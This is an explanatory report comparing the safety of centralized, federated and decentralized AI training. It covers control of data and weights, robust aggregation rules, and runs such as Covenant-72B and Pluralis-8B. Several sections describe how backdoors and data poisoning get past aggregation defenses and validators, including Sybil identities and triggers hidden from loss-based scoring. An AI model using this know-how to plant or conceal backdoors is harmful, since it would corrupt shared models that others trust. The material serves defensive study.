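# Safety of federated and decentralized AI compared with centralized frontier development

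## The arrangements compared and who controls what in each

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the program turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. Usually one company collects the data, trains the model on hardware it owns or rents, keeps the weights on its own servers and decides who may use the model. Other projects split the work. Hospitals can train a shared model without showing one another their patients' records. Strangers can lend graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training) to train a model that none of them could afford to train alone.

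When several parties share the work of developing a model, the safety work is also divided among them. Someone has to screen what the participants send in, test the finished model for hidden behavior, keep it from people who would misuse it, and switch it off if it does harm. A company that controls the whole process can assign these jobs to its own staff. In a shared project, the party that could notice a problem often can't fix it.

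### The arrangements, and the terms that people confuse

The arrangements differ in who owns the machines and who holds the data:

- centralized development: one organization owns or rents the hardware, holds the data and weights, and decides who uses the model;
- multi-site training: one organization trains a single model across several distant data centers;
- federated learning: parties train on data they keep and send only model updates to a coordinator, which combines the updates or decides who takes part;
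- decentralized training: independent parties contribute computers to train one model over the internet;
- decentralized inference: many independent parties run a finished model for users on their own computers.

Writers on AI policy often use "distributed" and "decentralized" interchangeably. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) proposed distinguishing them by the number of parties and locations involved in training. One party trained xAI's Grok 3 at one location, and one party trained OpenAI's GPT-4.5 across many locations. Many parties trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, across many locations. The paper gives no example of many parties training a model with their machines in one place.

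They use "distributed training" to mean the multi-site training in the list above. Companies use it mainly because a single site can't easily supply enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues put the demand of the largest runs in 2025 well above 100 megawatts, with projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Using several sites changes little for safety because the same staff still control the data and logs and can shut the system down, though the company has more buildings and cables to protect.

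Kryś and colleagues define decentralized training strictly, as training with no central coordinating entity. A project can fall short of this definition by synchronizing the model through one server (algorithmic centralization) or by having an organization assign work to each GPU and monitor whether it gets done (operational centralization). Kryś and colleagues acknowledged that no training protocol was yet fully decentralized. The looser definition in the list is therefore more useful, because it includes existing projects.

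In both federated learning and decentralized training, many parties send in model updates. Parties in federated learning contribute data that nobody else may see, while those in decentralized training contribute computers and usually train on public text supplied by the organizer. An organizer who knows which text a contributor was supposed to use can check the contributor's work against it. The coordinator of a federated project among hospitals can't do this, because it may not see the data each hospital trained on.

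A decentralized project may still restrict who can join. A project is permissionless if anyone who follows the protocol can join without having their identity approved. INTELLECT-1 was decentralized but admitted only participants on an approved list (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*).

How a model was trained does not determine how people run it. BigScience's *Petals* is a decentralized inference network in which each volunteer loads part of a model and other volunteers serve the rest. It offers Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which Meta trained centrally. Volunteers can run the model this way because its weights are open for anyone to download and use.

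### One training step

A language model learns by predicting text. In each step, the computer uses the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a batch of passages. It then calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were. Working backwards through the model, it calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. These values form the gradient. An optimizer, the rule for adjusting weights, then moves each weight slightly to lower the loss. A large run repeats this tens or hundreds of thousands of times.

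Someone can interfere with a model by changing the training text, the arithmetic or the weights. In centralized development, the company's engineers can see and change all three. An outsider can reach only the text, for example by publishing pages that the company later collects.

A data center splits each step over thousands of chips, which exchange results before the next step begins. Home connections are far too slow for that. *AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such exchange for a model with billions of parameters would take tens of minutes over a residential line, while a step in a data center takes less than a second. Shared projects therefore have to exchange less data, or exchange it less often, and the method they use largely determines what each party can see.

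### One round of federated averaging

Federated averaging is the most common rule for combining updates in federated learning, according to Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers. A round goes as follows:

1. The coordinator's server sends the current weights *w* to the participants.
2. Each participant *k* trains the model for a while on its own data, which comprises *n<sub>k</sub>* examples, and arrives at new weights *w<sub>k</sub>*.
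3. Each participant sends back its update, the difference *w<sub>k</sub>* − *w*.
4. The server averages the updates in proportion to the amount of data behind them: *w*<sub>new</sub> = *w* + Σ (*n<sub>k</sub>*/*n*)(*w<sub>k</sub>* − *w*), where *n* is the total number of examples.

In step 4, the aggregation, the server averages the hospitals' proposed changes to each weight, in proportion to how many records each hospital reports. If a weight is 0.50, and a hospital with 1,000 records proposes raising it by 0.10 while one with 3,000 records proposes lowering it by 0.02, the new value is 0.50 + ¼ × 0.10 − ¾ × 0.02 = 0.51. The method relies on the hospitals to report their record counts accurately, because the server cannot count the records itself.

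Each participant sees its own data and, in every round, the complete model. It can change its update in any way. The server sees the updates but not the data, and it can leave participants out or send out a model other than the true average. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues write in their introduction to the method that updates do not reflect personal information, but they also list data and gradient leakage among the known attacks, so it is safer to assume that updates can leak data. Some projects add secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the updates.

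### Low-communication training and Covenant-72B

Low-communication training works like federated averaging, with participants training for many local steps before each exchange of updates. Its purpose is to save bandwidth, and no data has to stay private. The largest permissionless run that used it, organized by the company Covenant AI, trained the 72-billion-parameter language model Covenant-72B on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Contributors didn't need approval to join, but each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center GPUs, which limited participation to those with access to very expensive equipment.

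All contributors began a round with identical weights θ. Contributor *r* took 30 training steps on the text assigned to it and arrived at weights θ<sub>*r*</sub>, so that its update was Δ<sub>*r*</sub> = θ − θ<sub>*r*</sub>. It then compressed the update by keeping only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values and rounding them to two bits. A local buffer stored what the compression left out and fed most of it into the next round's update. Lidin and colleagues calculate that this made the updates more than 146 times smaller. The contributor uploaded the result to online storage that all participants could read, and a validator, a program that scores the updates, picked at most 20 of them. Every contributor downloaded the chosen updates and computed the new model itself:

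θ<sub>new</sub> = θ − α · (1/*R*) Σ Δ̂<sub>*r*</sub>

Here *R* is the number of chosen updates and Δ̂<sub>*r*</sub> is a compressed update. α sets how far the model moves and was 1 for most of the run. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of exchange, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time.

Every contributor thus held the full model throughout and could read everyone else's updates, but could not see the 20 minutes of training that others did between updates. At the run's settings (30 steps, 192 sequences per step, 2,048 tokens per sequence), a single update resulted from almost 12 million tokens of training on a stranger's machine.

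At least 70 different participants contributed to the run, with an average of 16.9 updates accepted per round. The resulting model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's centrally trained LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. The run was still small by the standards of the leading companies. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, counts about 160 chips, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands for a frontier model.

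Much of the project stayed centralized. Covenant AI's team chose, prepared and hosted the training text. They also changed the training schedule during the run, holding the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) flat for 13,500 steps when fewer contributors than planned took part, and lowering α to 0.65 near the end. The validator determined whose work counted. Updates went through the storage service of one company, Cloudflare. After the open run, the team fine-tuned the model on a further 14.8 billion tokens, mostly of conversations and instructions. Contributors could not take part in this stage, which most directly shapes how a chat model responds to requests.

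Covenant AI also depended on Bittensor, a blockchain network it did not control, to pay contributors in tokens for their AI work. The company left the network in April 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of running the network alone behind a three-member governing body, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. Dare also alleged that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant's parts of the network, Unchained reported. This is one side's account of a dispute, but if contributors come for the payments, whoever can suspend them can probably end a run without access to any of the machines.

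### Pipeline training and Pluralis-8B

In pipeline training, no contributor needs room for the whole model. The organizer cuts it into pipeline stages, groups of layers that one computer can hold, and each stage passes intermediate results to the next. Pluralis Research used this design for Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters that trained on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026. Its system, Agora, had seven stages and two kinds of participating program. Workers hold the weights of one stage and do the computing. Trainers hold the text and no weights, and they carry the intermediate results from worker to worker. A step goes like this:

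1. A trainer sends a passage to a worker in the first stage and gets intermediate results back.
2. The trainer passes these to a worker in the second stage, and so on until a worker in the last stage calculates the loss.
3. The trainer goes back through the same workers in reverse order with the error signal, and each worker calculates the gradient for its own stage and keeps it.
4. When the workers of a stage have together processed 2,048 passages, each adjusts its own copy of that stage.
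5. Every 20 steps, the workers of a stage average 5% of their weights, so that each weight comes up once in 400 steps.

A worker sees its own stage and the intermediate results that enter and leave it. It can return false results to the trainer or submit altered weights for averaging, which spreads the changes to the other copies of its stage. A trainer sees the text and everything that passes between the stages, and it can alter either.

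In total, 176 people or organizations operated the 330 contributed machines, most of which had consumer or workstation graphics cards. These machines could join only the five middle stages, so an operator with several machines might have collected several of those stages, but not the first or last.

The contributors never possessed the full weights, but Pluralis did. It ran the first and last stages alone, kept four of its own machines in each middle stage and saved copies of the weights to cloud storage every 500 steps. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights, but they also say that the run "was not decentralized" and depended on specific Pluralis machines.

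Pluralis also controlled admission, through a service called the Authorizer. The service could check a machine's hardware, connection and account, and whether it ran an unmodified copy of the software. It also chose each machine's stage. The run took about 60 contributors at a time and turned away 99.98% of more than 3.3 million join requests, mostly because it was full. Of 612 applicants, 208 got in at least once. Each admitted machine received a short-lived signed credential, and other machines refused connections without one. Pluralis could expel a contributor by not renewing the credential.

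Once a machine had joined, Pluralis saw much less. It could not log in to the machine or confirm that the machine was doing its assigned work, so it relied on measurements the machine sent and notices the machines posted for one another. Only Pluralis's own machines computed the averages, because a home computer that dropped out midway would have left part of the model unaveraged. This also kept strangers from controlling the aggregation.

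The two runs therefore centralized different functions. Covenant AI let every contributor hold the model and do the averaging, but chose whose updates counted. Pluralis did the averaging itself, held both ends of the model and decided who could join. In Kryś and colleagues' terms, Covenant-72B was mainly operationally centralized, while Pluralis-8B was both operationally and algorithmically centralized.

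### Who holds what

| Arrangement | Data | Weights | Logs | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Multi-site | Developer, at several sites | Developer, at several sites | Developer | Developer |
| Federated | Each party keeps its own | Coordinator and all parties | Coordinator for the rounds, each party for its own training | Coordinator can end the rounds, but parties keep their last copy |
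| Decentralized training, full copies (Covenant-72B) | Organizer prepares it, contributors download it | Every contributor | Updates are visible to all participants, local steps only to the contributor | Organizer can end the run but cannot recall copies |
| Decentralized training, pipeline (Pluralis-8B) | Organizer assigns it to trainers | One stage per worker, all stages with the operator | Operator, largely from what machines report | Operator, by switching off the first or last stage |
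| Decentralized inference (Petals) | Users supply inputs, contributors process them | A part with each contributor, and anyone can download the whole if the weights are open | Each contributor, for its own machine | Each contributor, for its own machine |

The table describes control during training or serving. If the organizer publishes the weights afterwards, as Covenant AI did, the last column no longer applies to the model itself, whichever arrangement produced it.

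### Four adversaries and one test

Each arrangement has to reckon with some or all of the following people:

- A contributor supplies data, computation or updates. A hostile one may want to poison the model, that is, corrupt it through its training data or through updates. The aim may be a backdoor, hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Others only want payment for work they did not do. One person may also pose as many contributors (Sybil identities) to gain influence or to return after a ban.
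- A coordinator combines the updates or decides who takes part. A dishonest one can favor some contributors, pass around an altered model or study the updates for private information.
- A user sends requests to the finished model or downloads it, and may want help with something harmful.
- An insider has legitimate access to the systems of the developer or coordinator and abuses it. At Pluralis, for example, a person with the Authorizer's signing key could have admitted any machine.

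One person can fill more than one of these roles. On Petals, for example, a contributor may also be a user. Users there can look at the model's intermediate results, fine-tune the model and send requests along custom paths through its layers, which a company's interface normally doesn't allow.

How hard a safety job is under a given arrangement depends on who has the information to notice the problem, who has the authority to decide and who has the means to act. The job is easiest when one party has all three, though everyone else must then trust that party and its insiders. Pluralis had all three when expelling a faulty machine from Pluralis-8B, since it collected the measurements, made the rules and issued the credentials. The information was the weak point because much of it came from the machine under suspicion.

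Withdrawing a model is harder when other people hold copies of it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over cybersecurity concerns (Miller, 2026, *Washington Pulls the Plug on Anthropic's Most Powerful AI*). The government had the authority to order this, and Anthropic could comply because it served the models from systems it controlled. If someone found a dangerous flaw in Covenant-72B, its makers could publish a warning and a corrected version, but they could not make the contributors, or anyone who has since downloaded the model, delete the old one.

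## Screening the updates that contributors send

A company that trains a model on its own machines doesn't have to verify that an update is genuine, because its own software computed it. Hostile input reaches the model mainly through text from the public web. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), earlier research found that tampering with such text is practical. The company can at least filter the text before training and re-examine it if the model later misbehaves.

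A hostile contributor can send a harmful update directly, without training on any data. The coordinator receives millions or billions of numbers, often with no reliable record of how the contributor produced them. It must then decide how much each update should count, based on the numbers themselves or their effect on the model. Rules designed to limit the influence of bad updates are called robust aggregation. Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, whether through malice or malfunction.

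### Why a plain average fails

Suppose ten contributors each propose a change to a single weight. Nine send about 1.0 and the tenth sends −50. The mean is (9 × 1.0 − 50)/10 = −4.1, so one contributor has reversed a change that the other nine agreed on. The median, or middle value, is still 1.0. If the coordinator first limits every value to a size of 2, the −50 becomes −2 and the mean is 0.7.

No choice of weights in the average solves this. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a single hostile participant who knows what the others sent can make any weighted average equal any value, as long as its own update has nonzero weight. This applies to federated averaging, which is a weighted average. In the example, the tenth contributor could make the mean exactly 7 by sending 61.

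### Five ways to limit one contributor's influence

In the formulas below, *u<sub>i</sub>* is the update from contributor *i*, *n* is the number of contributors, and ‖*u*‖ is the length of an update *u*, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects the one update that lies closest to its neighbors. The coordinator first assumes a maximum number *f* of hostile contributors. It then gives each update a score and applies the update with the lowest:

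*s*(*i*) = Σ ‖*u<sub>i</sub>* − *u<sub>j</sub>*‖², summed over the *n* − *f* − 2 updates *u<sub>j</sub>* closest to *u<sub>i</sub>*

The sum leaves out distant updates because including them would let some hostile contributors shift the center of the group by sending extreme values. An accomplice's update at the new center would then be selected.

Krum's guarantee requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, which allows up to three hostile contributors out of ten. It also requires the honest updates to be independent estimates of the same gradient, without much noise. With ten contributors, the formula in the proof limits how far an honest update may typically differ from the true gradient to about a fifth of the gradient's length if one contributor is hostile, and about a ninth if three are.

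The coordinate-wise median treats every weight separately and takes the middle of the proposed values:

*g<sub>k</sub>* = median(*u*<sub>1*k*</sub>, …, *u<sub>nk</sub>*)

Here *u<sub>ik</sub>* is contributor *i*'s proposed change to weight *k*. The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values for each weight, a share β at either end, and averages the set *U<sub>k</sub>* that remains:

*g<sub>k</sub>* = 1/((1 − 2β)*n*) · Σ *u<sub>ik</sub>*, summed over *U<sub>k</sub>*

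The median tolerates hostile contributors as long as they make up less than half of the total. The trimmed mean tolerates them up to a share β, which the coordinator has to set in advance by guessing how many attackers there might be.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analyzed both rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, assuming that all machines draw their data from the same source. For strongly convex problems, a mathematically convenient class, they showed that no method can achieve an error smaller than the order of α/√*N* + 1/√(*Nn*), where α is the hostile share, *N* is the number of examples on each machine and *n* is the number of machines. The trimmed mean achieves an error of this order. If the hostile share stays the same, adding machines shrinks only the second term, and the first shrinks only when each machine has more data.

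Even when most contributors are honest, the median of all updates can point in the wrong direction. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which three honest contributors send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two hostile ones send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, so the model would move in the opposite direction from the honest average.

Norm clipping shortens any update longer than a limit τ and then takes the average:

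*g* = (1/*n*) Σ *u<sub>i</sub>* · min(1, τ/‖*u<sub>i</sub>*‖)

Clipping, which shrinks any update larger than a limit τ, relies on harmful updates being unusually large. Among *n* contributors, *f* attackers can still move the average by up to *f*τ/*n* in every round. Clipping therefore has no share of attackers at which it suddenly fails, but it only slows an attack, and a patient attacker can continue over many rounds. A variant called centered clipping limits each update's distance from an estimate of the honest average. It has a proven guarantee when up to 10% of contributors are hostile.

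The coordinator can also compare the updates with a trusted reference. It trains on its own small, clean dataset to get a reference update *u*<sub>0</sub>, then weights each contributor's update by how well it agrees with the reference, for example by max(0, cos(*u<sub>i</sub>*, *u*<sub>0</sub>)). The cosine is 1 when two updates point the same way and negative when they point in opposing directions, so this formula gives zero weight to updates that oppose the reference. The method does not need a majority of contributors to be honest, because the coordinator judges updates against its own data, but those data must resemble the contributors' data. In *BackFed*, a set of standardized tests for backdoor attacks and defenses, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object that a coordinator holding such data contradicts the privacy guarantees of federated learning.

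All five rules require someone to inspect individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

### When honest contributors differ

If the attacker in the example were instead an honest hospital that treats many patients with a rare disease and sends 5, the true average of the ten updates would be 1.4. Krum, the median and a trimmed mean with β = 0.1 would all return 1.0, as though the hospital had not taken part, and clipping to size 2 would return 1.1. The model would therefore learn little or nothing from the hospital with the most unusual information.

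*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) measured this effect on a model that recognizes handwritten digits. In one test, all 20 participants were honest, but some digits were much rarer than others. In another, 5 of 25 participants were hostile and copied the update of one honest participant. The table gives the percentage of test images that the resulting models classified correctly.

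| Rule | No attackers, similar data | No attackers, differing data | 5 of 25 copy an honest participant, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79 | 98.75 | 92.73 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 | 37.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 | 64.27 |
| Centered clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 | 91.53 |

When participants held different data and none were attackers, Krum and the median did more harm than good. The models learned only the two or three most common digits. In the copying attack, every hostile update was valid, so the coordinator had no grounds for rejecting any single one. The attack worked by giving one participant's data too much weight.

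Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a partial remedy called bucketing. The coordinator shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies the robust rule to the group averages, which differ less from one another. With groups of two, the median's accuracy in the test without attackers rose from 80.36% to 95.59%. However, one attacker can spoil a whole group. Five attackers among 25 participants send a fifth of the updates but could spoil 5 of the 13 groups. Even with bucketing, Krum reached only 53.15% accuracy in the copying attack.

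A more basic limit remains. An update that looks strange may come from an attacker or from an honest party with strange data, and the coordinator often can't tell which. Karimireddy and colleagues turned this into a proof. Let δ be the hostile share and ζ² the average squared distance between one honest participant's gradient and the average honest gradient. For any training method, there are cases in which the expected squared length of the gradient at the end is at least of the order of

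δζ²

The gradient is zero at the best possible model, so this is an error floor that longer training does not lower. Doubling the share of hostile participants doubles the floor, while doubling the typical difference between honest participants quadruples it. The floor disappears if there are no attackers or if all honest participants have equivalent data.

One way around this is to use a model flexible enough to fit everyone's data at once. Near the best model, the honest gradients then all shrink toward zero, so an attacker's update stands out. The proof for this case requires the share of hostile participants to be small relative to how much the participants differ. The authors think most realistic models are flexible enough.

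When a project chooses a rule, where the data comes from therefore matters as much as the number of suspected attackers. An organizer that shuffles public text before handing it out keeps ζ small. Hospitals with different patients can't redistribute their data this way, and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit such skewed data to manipulate the shared model. These results also concern overall accuracy, which a backdoor leaves almost unchanged.

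### The dispute over realistic attackers

Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether anyone could plant a backdoor in a real federated system. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) tested a defense that clips updates and adds random noise. The backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a single round (50 out of 1,000 in the experiment). Tighter clipping and more noise stopped it, but also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018), one of ten participants was hostile, and in 26 of 40 rounds Krum selected that participant's update. The model still performed well on ordinary inputs, so measuring its accuracy would not have revealed the attack.

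Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, replied that earlier experiments had made attacks too easy. In their own experiments, they used handwriting samples grouped by the person who wrote them, and let honest participants hold correctly labeled examples of the inputs that the attacker wanted the model to get wrong. The attack's success then depended largely on the share of attackers and the complexity of the backdoor task. Clipping the updates and adding a little noise made the attack less successful without hurting the model's overall performance.

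Clipping did not block backdoors equally well on every task. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) found that it cut a backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still succeeded 60% to 70% of the time after clipping, and adding noise lowered these rates by only a few percentage points. A project that trains a text model therefore shouldn't rely on results from images.

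Part of the disagreement comes from expressing the attacker's strength as a percentage of participants. If ten hospitals train a model together, an attacker who compromises one of them controls 10%. In a simulated Reddit experiment with 83,293 users, 10% is more than 8,300 accounts or devices. An attacker would find it difficult to control that many in a phone company's keyboard app, so percentages that are alarming for a small consortium may be unrealistic for a service with millions of users.

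Dao and colleagues built *BackFed* because incompatible experiments had made such results hard to compare. They assumed that the attacker controlled 10% of participants and that the coordinator chose participants at random and had no clean data. The models were small, with fewer than 20 million parameters. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 10 of the 100 participants took part in each round, so the attacker controlled an average of one per round. The attack began after the model had finished learning its main task and lasted 300 rounds. The table shows the attack success rate in percent, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

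| Rule | Fixed trigger, many rounds | Rare inputs as triggers, many rounds | Optimized trigger (IBA), many rounds | Fixed trigger, one round with enlarged updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2 | 46.6 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 59.5 | 50.7 | 100.0 | 49.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 57.3 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 32.5 | 100.0 | 75.8 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 46.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

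Clipping and the trimmed mean stopped the attack that used one round of enlarged updates, but did little against a patient attacker whose updates looked ordinary. The fixed-trigger attack was more successful under the trimmed mean than under a plain average. Krum resisted the patient attack but failed against the single-round one, because the enlarged hostile updates lay far from the honest ones and close to one another. A coordinator has to choose a rule before knowing which attack to expect.

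The median and trimmed mean did help the model recover faster. After the fixed-trigger attack ended, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for 263 rounds under plain averaging, but for only 20 under the trimmed mean and 6 under the median.

The column of 100% results partly reflects weaknesses that the model already had, which screening updates can't remove. The attacker in those tests optimized the trigger against the current model, and the trigger already worked on up to 60% of images before any poisoning began.

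Most of the triggers in these experiments are artificial patterns, such as a small patch in an image. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) used natural-looking ones. With 2 of 8 participants hostile, a model that identified hair color learned to answer "black" when a person wore sunglasses. The attack succeeded 86.5% of the time under the trimmed mean and 84.5% under Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates. A simpler attack with the same trigger succeeded 52.1% of the time under Multi-Krum. A quarter of participants is a lot for an attacker to control, but the comparison shows that a defense may look much better against a simpler attack than against one designed to evade it.

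### Fine-tuning language models together

Results from small image models may well not apply to chatbots, but two studies from 2026 examined language models directly. Both studied fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model to a task. Participants trained an adapter, a comparatively small set of added weights, and sent only the adapter to the coordinator.

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) examines an attack that needs no hostile participant. The attacker plants poisoned examples in public or crowd-sourced data, and honest participants unknowingly train on them. In the experiments, ten participants trained two 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions over 100 rounds. When poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data and were spread among all participants, the backdoors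 succeeded between 93% and 99.5% of the time. With 2% poisoned, they still succeeded more than 70% of the time. The backdoors worked because each participant's update contained a weak push in the same direction. These pushes added up, while the many other differences between the updates partly cancelled out.

The attack's success also depended on how many participants had poisoned data. It succeeded less than 1% of the time when one in ten did, and more than 60% of the time when four in ten did. The abstract calls existing defenses "fundamentally ineffective" here, which is stronger than the results support. Krum and FreqFed, a method that looks for unusual frequency patterns in the updates, kept the success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data, but failed once a majority did. A poisoned dataset that most participants download could create that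 majority, so a project should keep track of which outside data its members use.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, returned to hostile participants and started from a different clue. Attackers who pursue the same backdoor tend to send updates that resemble one another, while honest participants with different data send more varied ones. Their method works in three steps:

1. The coordinator links any two participants whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8.
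2. For each participant, it counts the links, measures how close the participant is to everyone else in the network, and calculates how often it lies on the shortest path between two others.
3. It groups participants with similar values, requires the main group to contain more than half of them, and ignores the updates of everyone left outside.

The experiments used ten participants, up to four of them hostile, and three language models with about 7 billion parameters each. In tests where the backdoor made a LLaMA model produce negative statements, the method caught 95.5% of hostile updates on average and wrongly excluded 2.33% of honest ones. FreqFed caught 23.25% of hostile updates and wrongly excluded 51.66% of honest ones. FreqFed had done well in Zhao and colleagues' tests, where participants had similar data. In these experiments, participants' data differed and the attackers enlarged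 their updates, so FreqFed's performance evidently depends on the setting.

*FedGraph*'s abstract also reports attack success rates consistently below 10%. Some results were higher, including 21% in one test of jailbreaking (getting a model to answer requests it should refuse) and 18% in a test where the backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests. In a test of misclassification, the rates were 29% to 50%, but they were about as high without the backdoor's trigger, so they probably reflect ordinary mistakes. When participants' data differed strongly, the method caught 85.25% of hostile updates on average, but only 56.25% for one type of attack.

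The study's models predicted text very poorly with every method. Their perplexity, for which lower is better, was 353 with FedGraph and above 100,000 with the other methods. A model that a project would want to release might behave differently. Attackers who know the rule may also be able to make their updates less alike.

### How Covenant-72B scored its contributors

An organizer that supplies the training text can test an update on text it knows. Karimireddy and colleagues mention volunteer computing as a case where this can overcome the problem of contributors having different data.

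Covenant-72B's validator did this with a system called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had introduced it for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, which anonymous contributors trained over 20,000 rounds. The scoring works as follows:

1. Quick checks. The validator checks whether an update arrived on time and in the right format. Contributors in the smaller run also sent two values from each block of their model's weights, so that the validator could see whether they were working on the current version. Each failed check multiplied part of the contributor's score by 0.75, so four failures in a row cut it to about a third.
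2. Loss before and after. For a few contributors each round, the validator measures the model's loss *L* on a random sample of text *D*, applies a scaled-down version of the update Δ, and measures again. The score is *L*(θ, *D*) − *L*(θ − βΔ, *D*), where θ is the current model and β here sets the scale. A positive score means that the update improved the model's predictions.
3. Assigned against unassigned text. The validator repeats the measurement on the text that it had assigned to this contributor. Someone who trained on that text should improve the model more there than on other text. Someone who copied another contributor's update should not. The validator keeps a running average μ of the results, counting +1 when the assigned text improved more and −1 when it improved less.
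4. Persistent ranking. The same contributor's loss score can vary greatly from one round to the next, so the validator only uses it to rank the contributors that it tested in the same round. It feeds the rankings into a rating system for multiplayer games, which gives each contributor a rating that carries over between rounds.
5. Selection. The final score is the rating multiplied by μ. The highest-scoring contributors enter the average with equal weight. The smaller run took the top 15.
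6. Scaling. Before averaging, Covenant-72B's system scaled the updates relative to their median length, so that nobody could dominate by sending an enormous one. In the example with ten contributors, −50 would shrink to −1 and the mean would be 0.8.

In simulations by Lidin and colleagues, a contributor that processed twice as much text received a clearly higher rating, and one that fell three rounds behind quickly dropped in the ratings. Gauntlet therefore seems good at rewarding useful work and removing lazy or broken participants. Lidin and colleagues also name two remaining risks. A hostile contributor could go undetected, and a single bad update could get in before the contributor's score has fallen, though scaling the updates limits this second risk.

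Backdoors are more likely to go undetected, because the score is an average over ordinary text. Suppose an update plants a backdoor that raises the loss by 5 on every passage containing the trigger, and one passage in a million contains it. The average loss rises by 0.000005, far too little to notice among the normal variation between samples. If the validator's sample doesn't contain the trigger, the backdoor has no direct effect on the score. An update that combined real training on the assigned text with a backdoor could lower the loss on both samples and earn a good rating.

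Loss can still reveal an attack that damages the model's general performance. But as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* points out, typical evaluations can miss a backdoor. *PoTS* (2025), a paper on verifying training, reports the same weakness in an earlier method that looked for unauthorized data in weight updates and loss patterns. To find a backdoor, the organizer would have to recompute some of the contributors' unobserved training or test the model's behavior directly.

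### One attacker with many identities

Krum, the median and FedGraph assume that most participants are honest, and other rules assume an even larger honest share. Because these rules count participants, one person can defeat them by creating enough fake (Sybil) identities. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list Sybil attacks among the main threats to federated learning.

If one person adds false identities to a group of ten honest participants, the guarantee of a trimmed mean with β = 0.1 and centered clipping's proven limit of 10% both fail at the second false identity, since 2 of 12 participants is more than 10%. Krum's condition fails at the eighth and the median's at the tenth. Beyond that, the rule may protect the attacker. FedGraph, for instance, looks for a main group of more than half the participants, so it would accept a hostile majority as that group and treat the honest participants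 as outliers.

Dao and colleagues gave every participant the same weight in their tests, so that nobody could gain influence by overstating the size of their dataset. With equal weights, however, a participant can gain influence by registering twice.

A group of hospitals can largely prevent one party from using many identities by checking who its members are. A permissionless project lets anyone join, so it must make each identity hard to sustain instead. In Gauntlet, a new identity starts with a μ of zero and has to build it up. Copies of one update score badly in the test with assigned text, so each identity has to do its own training. The payment formula also squares the difference between a contributor's score and the lowest score. A contributor 10 points above the lowest gets 100 shares, while ten contributors each 1 point above it get 10 shares between them. This discourages people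 who want money from splitting up their hardware, but someone who wants to plant a backdoor may not care about the payment.

The cost of hardware is probably the stronger barrier. Covenant-72B accepted an average of 16.9 updates per round, so an attacker would have needed nine identities and at least 72 B200 chips to supply a majority. A company or government could rent that many chips. A backdoor might also need far less than a majority. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment, controlling 5% of participants was enough to insert one. A single accepted update made up about 6% of Covenant-72B's averaged update, although the two systems are too different for a direct comparison.

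Gauntlet's defenses against false identities also depend on an honest validator. Bittensor allows several validators, who must each put tokens at risk, and has a procedure for combining their scores. In the smaller run, though, the validator with the most tokens at stake supplied the list of contributors whose updates counted. Anyone who controlled that validator could have added their own identities without passing any of the tests.

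## When privacy protection hides the updates

Every screening method described so far requires someone to read individual updates. This was harmless for Covenant-72B because the organizer supplied the training text, but when a hospital joins a federated project, its update can reveal the records it trained on.

### What an update reveals

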